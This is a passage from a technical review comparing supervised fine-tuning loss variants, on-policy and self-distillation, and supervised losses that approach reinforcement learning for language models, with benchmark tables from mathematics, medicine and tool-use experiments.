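Another of their medical experiments casts doubt on favouring likely tokens. Training on only the half of the tokens that the frozen model rated most likely gave a score of 30.6. Training on the least likely half gave 35.7, almost the same as PriFT-prob's 35.8 and better than ordinary SFT's 33.4. In this subject, the model seems to have learned more from the less likely tokens.

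The next table shows results after training on 100,000 mathematics problems. The researchers sampled 16 answers to each test question and reported the average accuracy and the share of questions with at least one correct answer.

| Training | Qwen2.5-Math-7B, average | Qwen2.5-Math-7B, at least one correct | Qwen3-8B-Base, average | Qwen3-8B-Base, at least one correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 21.0 | 64.1 | 29.9 | 66.4 |
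| SFT | 23.5 | 55.5 | 23.2 | 55.0 |
| DFT | 35.9 | 53.9 | 36.4 | 57.4 |
| Anchored SFT | 35.9 | 60.9 | 35.0 | 62.3 |
| PriFT-prob | 39.7 | 68.6 | 36.7 | 63.8 |
| PriFT-mass | 40.7 | 69.6 | 39.2 | 65.6 |

DFT raised average accuracy but lowered the share of problems that the model could solve at all. PriFT avoided most or all of that loss. But none of the methods let Qwen3 solve more problems in 16 attempts than it could before training. PriFT also needs little extra compute or storage, since the frozen model can process the data once before training and store a single number per token.

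Hu and colleagues give the frozen model more information. In their Self-Privileged Fine-Tuning, its prompt includes the correct answer, while the model in training sees only the problem. By Bayes' rule, the weight of a token is then

original probability × (probability of the correct answer after the token / probability of the correct answer before it)

Suppose a token has an original probability of 0.2, and writing it raises the frozen model's probability of reaching the correct answer from 0.3 to 0.6. Its weight then doubles to 0.4. The method therefore favours steps that lead towards the answer, but only as estimated by the frozen model. For programming, putting the full solution in the prompt would reveal the tokens themselves, so Hu and colleagues use a short description of the algorithm instead. The description scored 59.7, against 57.7 for the full solution.

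Knowing the answer helped one model much more than the other. After training on 10,000 mathematics problems, Qwen2.5-Math-7B averaged 42.7 with this method and 38.7 with PriFT. Qwen3-8B-Base averaged 47.8 with this method and 48.6 with PriFT, though a variant that trains only on tokens with above-average weights in each response reached 49.7. When Hu and colleagues computed the token weights with the model being trained instead of a frozen copy, a smaller Qwen model's score fell from 32.9 to 29.8.

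### Choosing tokens by difficulty

DFT gives its largest weights to tokens that the model already predicts almost perfectly. InfoSFT, from Sabbaghi and colleagues, gives these tokens no weight at all. For a token with probability p, its weight is

p × [log(0.93 / 0.07) − log(p / (1 − p))], or zero if this is negative

The 0.93 is roughly the average probability that models give to the tokens of their own correct answers.

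Jia, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Which Tokens Should SFT Actually Learn?*, propose a similar method called TrimSFT. They measure difficulty by the gap Δ between the score of the demonstrated token and that of its strongest rival, and use the weight

exp(−(Δ − 1.5)² / (2 × 0.8²))

This is largest when the demonstrated token is about 4.5 times as likely as its rival. The table shows each method's weight as a share of its maximum. The TrimSFT values are for a case with only two possible tokens.

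| Probability of the demonstrated token | 0.01 | 0.1 | 0.5 | 0.8 | 0.95 | 0.99 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DFT | 0.01 | 0.10 | 0.50 | 0.80 | 0.95 | 0.99 |
| InfoSFT | 0.05 | 0.36 | 0.98 | 0.73 | 0 | 0 |
| TrimSFT | 0 | 0 | 0.17 | 0.99 | 0.20 | 0 |

Sabbaghi and colleagues prove that their rule brings the model closer to the demonstrator's distribution than DFT does for the same amount of movement, but the proof assumes that the model gives every demonstrated item a probability below about 0.13 when the constant is 0.93. Whole responses easily meet that condition. In mathematics, however, the average token has a probability of about 0.8, so the theorem doesn't cover most of the tokens they apply the method to.

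They also tested mathematics without random sampling, so that the model always chose its most likely token. The scores are percentages.

| Training | Qwen 1.5B, MATH500 | Qwen 1.5B, AMC | Qwen 7B, MATH500 | Qwen 7B, AMC | Llama 8B, MATH500 | Llama 8B, AMC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 33.2 | 34.9 | 52.8 | 39.8 | 3.2 | 0.9 |
| SFT | 61.6 | 31.3 | 53.4 | 39.9 | 24.0 | 8.4 |
| DFT | 59.2 | 30.1 | 65.4 | 34.1 | 15.5 | 6.0 |
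| InfoSFT | 66.2 | 41.0 | 69.7 | 43.4 | 27.8 | 13.2 |

DFT beat SFT in only one of the six comparisons. This is strong evidence that much of its advantage in earlier mathematics tests came from making the model less random, as the previous section suggested. The results of Hu and colleagues also support this explanation. They sampled less randomly than Wu and colleagues had, and DFT improved Qwen2.5-Math-7B by 2 points instead of 16, though they also used a tenth of the data. InfoSFT beat SFT in all six comparisons, so reduced randomness can't be the whole reason for its gains.

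Even with InfoSFT, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct didn't learn an unfamiliar format when Sabbaghi and colleagues trained it on DeepSeek-R1's reasoning, which begins with a special marker. The model scored 47.5% on AMC problems after InfoSFT, compared with 49.2% after one pass of SFT and 38.1% after DFT. It scored 50.9% after one pass of SFT followed by one of InfoSFT, but 52.4% after two passes of SFT.

TrimSFT beat DFT in mathematics on five of six models, by 0.6 to 2.5 points. Jia and colleagues tested each half of the method separately on Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B. Reducing the weight of only the hard tokens gave between 64.3% and 66.7% on MATH500, about the same as the full method, while reducing the weight of only the easy tokens gave at most 42.5%. Most of TrimSFT's benefit therefore comes from giving less weight to tokens that the model finds unlikely, which DFT also does.

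*Compatibility-Aware Dynamic Fine-Tuning for Large Language Models* (Zhou, Sheng and colleagues, 2026) applies the same idea to whole demonstrations. If a demonstration's average loss is z standard deviations above its batch's mean, the method multiplies its DFT loss by e⁻ᶻ, which is about 0.14 at two standard deviations. The paper reports an average mathematics score of 41.4 for Qwen2.5-Math-7B, against 37.2 for DFT. But its SFT and DFT averages match those of Wu and colleagues to two decimals for all five models, so Zhou, Sheng and colleagues probably did not rerun these baselines. Their method also rewrites difficult demonstrations after 3,000 updates, whereas one pass through the 100,000 examples Wu and colleagues used takes only about 390 updates.

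### Changing the target

Xie, Ban and colleagues (2026), in *A Unifying Lens on Supervised Fine-Tuning Through Target Distribution Design*, argue that choosing better weights can only achieve so much. They describe a loss by the distribution towards which it pushes the model:

target = γ × (all probability on the demonstrated token) + (1 − γ) × (some other distribution)

In SFT, γ is 1. When a method multiplies the loss by a weight w between 0 and 1, γ equals w and the other distribution is the model's current one, which produces no update. The weight therefore only changes how strongly the model imitates the demonstration, and provides no information about which alternative would be better.

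The paper's own method, Target-SFT, also sets γ to the model's probability for the demonstrated token. It builds the other distribution from the model's and a teacher's predictions. In the example below, the model strongly prefers a wrong token, and the demonstration uses an unusual but correct one. The teacher gives the three tokens probabilities of 0.10, 0.10 and 0.80, and its predictions have the same weight as the model's.

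| | Demonstrated token | Wrong alternative | Correct alternative |
|---|---|---|---|
| Current model | 0.01 | 0.60 | 0.39 |
| SFT target | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| DFT target | 0.02 | 0.59 | 0.39 |
| Target-SFT target | 0.05 | 0.29 | 0.66 |

DFT hardly changes anything, while Target-SFT moves the model towards the correct alternative. Anchored SFT also adds a second distribution, the original model's, but in this case that could only restore the original model's preference. Proximal SFT only rescales or removes the push towards the demonstrated token, so it is a weighting method by Xie and colleagues' own definition, although they group it with Anchored SFT.

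Target-SFT had the highest average score in all ten combinations of model and data. Its lead over DFT ranged from 0.2 to 5.1 points in five of the six mathematics settings. In the sixth, Qwen2.5-Math-7B was trained on long reasoning by DeepSeek-R1 and scored 32.2 with DFT, 40.6 with SFT and 49.5 with Target-SFT. In medicine, Llama-3.1-8B scored 38.6 with DFT, 47.4 with SFT and 47.7 with Target-SFT.

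Most of the teachers were instruction-tuned versions of the same models, so part of the gain comes from training their developers had already done. Imitating the teacher's probabilities at a fixed strength worked less well, which suggests that it helps to rely on the teacher mainly where the model gives the demonstration low probability.

### Anchored SFT on a 744-billion-parameter model

The largest published use of these methods is by Writer, a company that sells AI agents to businesses. Its own report on its product, *Palmyra x6 Technical Report* (Du, Kamble and colleagues, 2026), describes applying Anchored SFT to GLM-5.2, an open-weight model with 744 billion parameters, about 40 billion of them active for each token.

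They compared SFT and Anchored SFT in twelve development runs on an earlier base model and chose Anchored SFT with a penalty of 0.1. The training data were multi-step tasks that used tools, such as financial research. For each task, a model was given an outline of a successful solution and carried out the task itself, and a judge model checked its work. They did not use RL, but producing the data involved sampling and a form of verification.

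Palmyra x6 averaged 0.765 on six benchmarks, higher than five other leading models. It beat Writer's previous default model by about 0.3 on three of those benchmarks. These comparisons measure the combined effect of the base model, data and loss, so they can't show how much Anchored SFT contributed.

The training was also very light. A stricter filter kept 240 examples, or 37%, which implies a full set of about 650. One pass through that set in batches of 16 is only about 40 updates, and the learning rate was 5 × 10⁻⁷. With so little training, any loss function would probably have preserved most of the model's abilities.

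Writer's penalty differs from the published one too. It applies only to the demonstrated token and equals

0.1 × (ρ − 1 − log ρ), where ρ = original probability / current probability

If a token starts at a probability of 0.01 and is trained in isolation, this cancels DFT's small pull once the probability reaches about 0.011. Any token that starts below 0.025 stops rising in the same way. With Zhu and colleagues' penalty at the same strength, the token would eventually reach about 0.9. The model therefore learns even less from low-probability text with Writer's version than with theirs.

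### Comparisons with RL and tests of retention

Each study trained its SFT variants on the same demonstrations, so variants within a study can be compared fairly directly. Only the medical experiment of Zhu and colleagues directly compares them with RL. In that experiment, Anchored SFT averaged 42.03, GRPO 32.53 and DAPO 42.25. Anchored SFT took 39 minutes and DAPO nearly 22 hours. The training data also differed, because GRPO and DAPO sample several responses to each question while Anchored SFT has one demonstration.

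Anchored SFT beat DAPO by 2.1 points on questions from the same collection as the training data, but DAPO led by 0.5 and 2.3 points on the other two tests. These results fit the idea that RL transfers better, but the differences are small and come from one old model. Such a comparison also depends a lot on the choice of RL algorithm, since GRPO and DAPO differed by ten points.

RL still improves models trained with these losses, which is indirect evidence that the losses don't already provide everything RL does. RL with DAPO raised Qwen3-8B-Base's mathematics average from 39.2 to 47.7 after PriFT-mass, from 36.4 to 39.6 after DFT, and from 23.2 to 42.7 after SFT. SFT followed by RL therefore overtook DFT followed by RL. DFT concentrates on a few solutions, which may leave fewer for RL to discover. RL after Proximal SFT added about six points in mathematics for both models.

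The best evidence on retention comes from tests of Proximal SFT and InfoSFT. Sabbaghi and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on chemistry questions and tool use at several learning rates, then tested it on programming, instruction following and mathematics. InfoSFT gave a better trade-off between learning and forgetting than SFT or DFT on both tasks, although SFT reached the highest accuracy in tool use. Shenfeld and colleagues had earlier shown on similar tasks that RL causes less forgetting than SFT, but the InfoSFT experiment did not include RL.

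None of these experiments changed a rule between training and testing. Proximal SFT may be the best candidate for such a test because it preserved instruction following well, and Lin and colleagues' models failed partly because they stopped following the stated rule.

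## Do methods that add sampling or rewards get closer to RL?

The reweighted losses change how much a model learns from each demonstrated token, but the model still gets no feedback on its own responses. Other methods train on fresh samples, add scores from a teacher or verifier, or prepare the model for a later round of RL. Some match RL on mathematics tests, but they are more complicated or more expensive than SFT.

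### A teacher that scores every token

In on-policy distillation, a student model writes a response and a teacher model scores each token. The student trains on its own fresh samples, as in RL, and gets feedback on every token, as in SFT. Agarwal and colleagues described the method, which resembles DAgger, in *On-Policy Distillation of Language Models* (2023).

Thinking Machines Lab's *On-Policy Distillation* (2025) uses the ordinary policy gradient, with a separate advantage for each token yₜ:

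Aₜ = log π_teacher(yₜ | x, y₁ … yₜ₋₁) − log π_student(yₜ | x, y₁ … yₜ₋₁)

If the student gave a token a probability of 0.5 and the teacher gives it 0.05, the advantage is −2.3 and the token becomes less likely. If the student gave it 0.2 and the teacher gives it 0.6, the advantage is +1.1. The average advantage over the student's own tokens is the negative of the reverse KL divergence between the two models. The teacher only has to process the finished text once, which is much faster than generating it.

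The score measures agreement with the teacher, not correctness. In one example, the student treats a question about ice cubes in a frying pan as pure arithmetic and overlooks that the ice melts. The teacher penalises the phrases that begin the wrong approach but not the wrong final answer, because that answer follows from the preceding text.

The Qwen team had already compared the method with RL, starting both from a model trained on a teacher's responses:

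| Training | AIME 2024 (mathematics) | GPQA (science) | GPU-hours |
|---|---|---|---|
| SFT on the teacher's responses | 55.0% | 55.6% | not reported |
| followed by RL | 67.6% | 61.3% | 17,920 |
| followed by on-policy distillation | 74.4% | 63.3% | 1,800 |

Thinking Machines Lab obtained a similar result with Qwen3-8B-Base. SFT on 400,000 prompts brought it to 60% on AIME, and about 150 updates of on-policy distillation raised that to 70%. The lab extrapolates from its SFT runs that SFT alone would need about 2 million prompts to reach 70%. On that estimate, distillation needs 9 times less computation if the demonstrations already exist, and 30 times less if a teacher still has to generate them. These ratios cover only the gain from 60% to 70%. If the first 400,000 prompts are counted for both methods, distillation needs about three to four times less computation.

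In a more direct comparison, the lab trained Qwen3-8B-Base with RL, then used it as the teacher for a fresh copy of the base model. The copy caught up in fewer than 10 updates, compared with 70 for RL, and the lab estimates that this took 50 to 100 times less computation. The copy could even learn from 5,120 responses to a single prompt. RL was still needed to find the better strategy, but the result means that most of RL's computation goes into finding it, and another model can then learn it with much less.

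On-policy distillation can also restore lost abilities. Training Qwen3-8B on a mixture of company documents and chat lowered its instruction-following score from 85% to 79%. Distillation from the original Qwen3-8B raised it to 83%, while accuracy on questions about the documents rose from 36% to 41%. SFT was less suited to this. When the lab fine-tuned Qwen3-32B on its own unfiltered responses, which should have left it unchanged, instruction following got worse. The lab argues that each batch differs slightly from the model's true distribution, so every update moves the model a little and the fixed responses become increasingly off-policy.

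### When the student can't follow the teacher

Later experiments were less successful. In *Revisiting On-Policy Distillation*, Fu, Huang and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct with OpenThinker3-7B as the teacher. The student's average on five mathematics tests rose from 28.2 to 36.4, far below the teacher's 56.0. The teacher had been trained by SFT from the same Qwen model, so SFT had improved that model much more than on-policy distillation did, though probably with more training.

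Part of the problem was that the two models can split the marker that opens a passage of reasoning into different tokens, so the teacher gives a low probability to text it would have written itself. Ignoring such markers raised the student's average to 40.7. With the markers still included, comparing the models on several of the teacher's most likely tokens, instead of only the token the student wrote, raised the average to 41.7.

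Repetition is harder to fix. Once a student has written the same sentence several times, writing it again may be the likeliest continuation even for a good teacher, so the loop earns high scores. Zhang, Liao and colleagues (2026), in *When Students Fail to Learn from Teachers*, call this spurious agreement. They also explain why a student can fail to adopt what the teacher prefers. For a small step, the change in the probability p of a sampled token is between one and two times

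step size × A × p × (1 − p)²

Suppose the teacher gives a token a probability of 0.9 and the student gives it 0.001. The advantage is large, at 6.8, but the change is only about 0.007 to 0.014 times the step size, and the student samples the token once in a thousand tries. DFT also makes only small updates to tokens that the model being trained gives a low probability.

In a real network, a mismatch at one token can also disrupt the updates for other tokens. With Qwen3-1.7B-Base as the student, one end-of-text token had an advantage of −22.5, meaning the student assigned it about six billion times the probability that the teacher did. Among 200 tokens, that one accounted for 32% of the influence that tokens had on each other's updates. The proposed remedy switches to forward KL wherever the student gives too little probability to the teacher's preferred tokens. It raised average accuracy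 by 1.4 to 2.5 points in mathematics and by 2.9 to 3.4 in programming.

*Why On-Policy Distillation Sometimes Fails* (2026) likewise describes runs that stalled while student and teacher still differed substantially. These failures help explain why Thinking Machines Lab did better. Its student had already learned to reason from 400,000 demonstrations, so it could produce most of what the teacher would reward. On-policy distillation therefore works best after SFT, as RL does. It also needs a teacher that is good at the task and exposes its token probabilities, which rules out many closed models.

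### A model that acts as its own teacher

*Self-Distillation Enables Continual Learning* (Shenfeld, Damani and colleagues, 2026) removes the need for a separate teacher. Its method, Self-Distillation Fine-Tuning (SDFT), uses the same model as student and teacher, with different prompts. The student's prompt contains only the question, while the teacher's also includes a demonstration and an instruction to answer in its own way. The student writes one response, and training moves the student's probabilities for each next token towards the teacher's. The teacher's weights are a running average of the student's, because a frozen teacher fell behind and an exact copy made training unstable.

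This works only if the model can make good use of a demonstration in its prompt. On a tool-use task, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct solved 42% of cases unaided and 100% with the demonstration. With the demonstration, it also stayed closer to its original behaviour than an SFT model did (KL divergence of 0.68 versus 1.26).

The table shows accuracy on each new task, followed by the average on six tests of earlier abilities. That average was 65.5 before training.

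| Training | Science: new / old | Tool use: new / old | Medicine: new / old |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 32.1 / 65.5 | 42.9 / 65.5 | 30.1 / 65.5 |
| SFT | 66.2 / 53.4 | 63.2 / 56.3 | 35.5 / 60.2 |
| DFT | 54.8 / 60.2 | 64.2 / 60.8 | 36.2 / 64.0 |
| SDFT | 70.2 / 64.5 | 70.6 / 65.4 | 40.2 / 65.4 |

(The paper prints 56.0 for SFT's old abilities after tool use, but the individual scores average 56.3.)

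SDFT learned more than SFT and DFT on all three tasks and forgot almost nothing. DFT also forgot less than SFT here, although it did not in two of the three models that Diao and colleagues tested. The researchers chose each method's settings by accuracy on the new task, so SFT might have forgotten less with gentler settings, but it would probably also have learned less. They did not include RL in the comparison.

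Fresh samples accounted for part of the gain. On the tool-use task, students trained on a fixed set of the same teacher's responses did better than those trained with ordinary SFT but worse than those trained with SDFT.

In another experiment, the model was taught facts about natural disasters in 2025, which happened after its training data ended. On indirect questions, such as which countries needed humanitarian aid, SDFT scored 98% and SFT 80%. But SDFT's teacher's prompt included the source article as well as the answer, while SFT trained only on questions and answers, so this gap is not strong evidence that SDFT generalises better. On direct questions, SDFT scored 89% with both in the teacher's prompt and 75% with only the article. With only the answer, which is the information SFT had, SDFT scored below 75%, compared with 80% for SFT.

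SDFT's advantage over SFT also depends on the size of the model. On the science task, SDFT did worse than SFT at 3 billion parameters, but beat it by 4 points at 7 billion and by 7 points at 14 billion. Larger models are better at learning from an example in the prompt, so they make better teachers.

SDFT can preserve an existing style of reasoning but has trouble creating one. SFT on medical answers that contained no reasoning shortened the responses of Olmo-3-7B-Think, a reasoning model, and lowered its accuracy from 31.2% to 23.5%, while SDFT raised it to 43.7%. However, SDFT struggled to teach a model to reason at length if it did not already do so, which is where SFT on long demonstrations has been most useful. Students also sometimes began with phrases such as "Based on the text" when they had no text, because they had learned from a teacher that had one.

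SDFT took about 2.5 times as many operations as SFT and four times as long. It still uses much less compute than RL with many rollouts per problem, and it needs no verifier. Hugging Face's *Distillation in 2026 (so far)* (2026) lists Cursor's coding model Composer 2.5 among those trained with self-distillation.

### A supervised loss for wrong answers

Neither form of distillation uses a verifier. Negative-aware Fine-Tuning (NFT), from Chen, Zheng and colleagues (2025), in *NFT*, does, but it replaces the policy gradient with a supervised loss. The model samples several answers to each question, and a program marks them right or wrong. If a share s is right, the model's distribution is a mixture:

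π_old = s × π_right + (1 − s) × π_wrong

The aim is to learn π_right. Right answers show it directly, and wrong answers show it indirectly, because rearranging the equation gives π_wrong in terms of π_right. NFT therefore fits both with one network. If R is an answer's new probability divided by its old one, the loss is

−log R for a right answer

−log [(1 − s × R) / (1 − s)] for a wrong answer

At the start of an update, R is 1. A right answer then gets an upward push of 1 and a wrong one a downward push of s / (1 − s). If three in four answers are right, each wrong answer has three times the effect of a right one. Multiplying the loss for each question by √[(1 − s) / s] changes these pushes to 0.58 and 1.73, the same as GRPO's advantages. The researchers prove that the two methods have identical gradients when the samples come from the current model. They differ only in how they limit updates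 once the model has moved.

The two also perform similarly in practice. The table gives average scores on six mathematics tests. Rejection fine-tuning is essentially Iterative-SFT, which trains only on correct answers that the model itself has just generated.

| Training | Qwen2.5-Math-7B | Qwen2.5-32B |
|---|---|---|
| None | 31.6 | 29.6 |
| Rejection fine-tuning | 48.3 | 52.8 |
| GRPO | 49.5 | not tested |
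| DAPO | 51.2 | 59.9 |
| NFT | 51.7 | 59.2 |

Rejection fine-tuning achieves about four fifths of NFT's gain, so most of the benefit comes from fresh, verified samples. Training on wrong answers matters more in the larger model, where NFT leads rejection fine-tuning by 6.4 points. Wrong answers don't change the expected direction of the update when samples are fresh, so they probably help by making updates less noisy, or by correcting the model when it takes several steps on the same samples. They also seem to preserve variety, since the model's choices became more predictable with rejection fine-tuning and less predictable with NFT and DAPO.

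NFT shows that training with a supervised loss can match RL. But it needs the same verifier and rollouts as GRPO, so it saves few resources. All six tests were also in mathematics, the subject the model was trained on.

### Choosing SFT for the RL that follows

Many developers run RL after SFT, so they care about the score after both. *Good SFT Optimizes for SFT, Better SFT Prepares for Reinforcement Learning* (Zhang, Xu and colleagues, 2026) trained models on logic puzzles with a range of SFT losses, then ran the same RL on each. The ranking of the losses often changed after RL. For Qwen3-1.7B-Base, skipping unlikely tokens gave the best score after SFT and the worst after RL. PriFT's results had shown a similar reversal between SFT and DFT.

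Their own method, PEAR, weights each token by how plausible the rest of the demonstration is for the model in training. If π₀ is the model that wrote the demonstration and T its length, the weight of token t is

γ^(T − t) × [π(yₜ₊₁) / π₀(yₜ₊₁)] × … × [π(y_T) / π₀(y_T)]

A step gets little weight if the model is unlikely to continue from it as the demonstration does, because RL will rarely visit that continuation. In DFT, the weight depends only on the token itself. The method limits each ratio to between 0.92 and 1.35, so a weight can change substantially only over many tokens.

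Setting γ to 0.999 also favours the end of a demonstration. Even if every ratio were 1, a token 5,000 places from the end would have a weight of 0.007. This can't explain the whole benefit, because a version that gives every token in a response the same weight also beat SFT.

In one experiment, RL used a different collection of puzzles from SFT. The scores are percentages after RL.

| Qwen3 base model | RL alone | SFT, then RL | PEAR, then RL |
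|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 billion parameters | 2.8 | 8.4 | 13.1 |
| 1.7 billion | 2.8 | 13.1 | 38.3 |
| 4 billion | 8.0 | 49.5 | 59.8 |
| 8 billion | 15.0 | 53.3 | 61.7 |

For the two larger models, adding any SFT mattered far more than the choice of weights. In mathematics, PEAR raised the average after RL by 4 to 6 points in three models. In a fourth, a DeepSeek model that could already reason, the average rose from 14% to 39%, but ordinary SFT had probably damaged that model, since it ended at half the score of Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B. PEAR also beat DFT and Proximal SFT after RL. Weighting each token by only its own ratio lowered the result in three of four models, so the gain depends on taking later tokens into account.

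PEAR adds little compute to SFT, but the RL stage still needs its own. PEAR also needs the token probabilities of the model that generated the data. When the researchers estimated these probabilities with another Qwen model, the best substitute worked about as well.

The researchers also tried a mixed loss in the SFT stage. They replaced half of 100,000 correct demonstrations with wrong ones and trained the model to make the wrong ones less likely. This further improved the score after RL with the same amount of data. Like RL, the method uses negative examples, but it doesn't draw fresh samples from the model during training.

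A fuller mixture would combine imitation and rewards in a single run. Thinking Machines Lab proposes this as future work, as do Shenfeld, Damani and colleagues, and LMSYS (2026) describes training software that lets a student learn from a teacher and from its environment at the same time. None of the experiments above compares such a mixture with imitation or rewards alone, so they don't show whether it would do better than SFT followed by RL.

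### When RL memorises

The demonstrations used before RL can also determine whether RL generalises. In *When Can LLMs Learn to Reason with Weak Supervision?*, Rahman, Shen and colleagues (2026) ran GRPO with only eight training problems, with answer labels that were mostly wrong, or with no labels. Without labels, they rewarded the model for giving its most common answer.

Trained on eight mathematics problems, Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct came close to its maximum training reward after 55 updates, having gained 10.8 points on MATH500 and 3.9 on a science test. Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B took 302 updates and gained 29.7 and 10.5 points on the same tests. Llama also learned wrong labels almost as fast as right ones, and many of its correct answers came after reasoning that did not support them. The researchers conclude that Llama was memorising answers, even though each reward carries little information.

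Qwen2.5-Math had seen far more mathematics in pretraining, so the researchers tested whether training a Llama model before RL could make it behave similarly. They started from Llama-3.2-3B-Base, either unchanged or after further pretraining on 52 billion tokens of mathematics. They then ran SFT on 43,500 problems, with either full reasoning or only the final solutions. The table shows how much RL improved the models on new problems.

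| Training before RL | Eight problems | Most common answer | 70% wrong labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| SFT on solutions | little or none | little or none | little or none |
| SFT on reasoning | modest | modest | little or none |
| Further pretraining, SFT on solutions | little or none | little or none | modest |
| Further pretraining, SFT on reasoning | largest | largest | largest |

The standard instruction-tuned Llama did not improve in any of the three settings. SFT on reasoning made RL generalise where it had otherwise memorised. Further pretraining strengthened this effect but could not replace the SFT. The demonstrations with reasoning contained about four times as many tokens as the solutions, so the amount of SFT may have contributed. The experiment also covers only one small model trained on mathematics.
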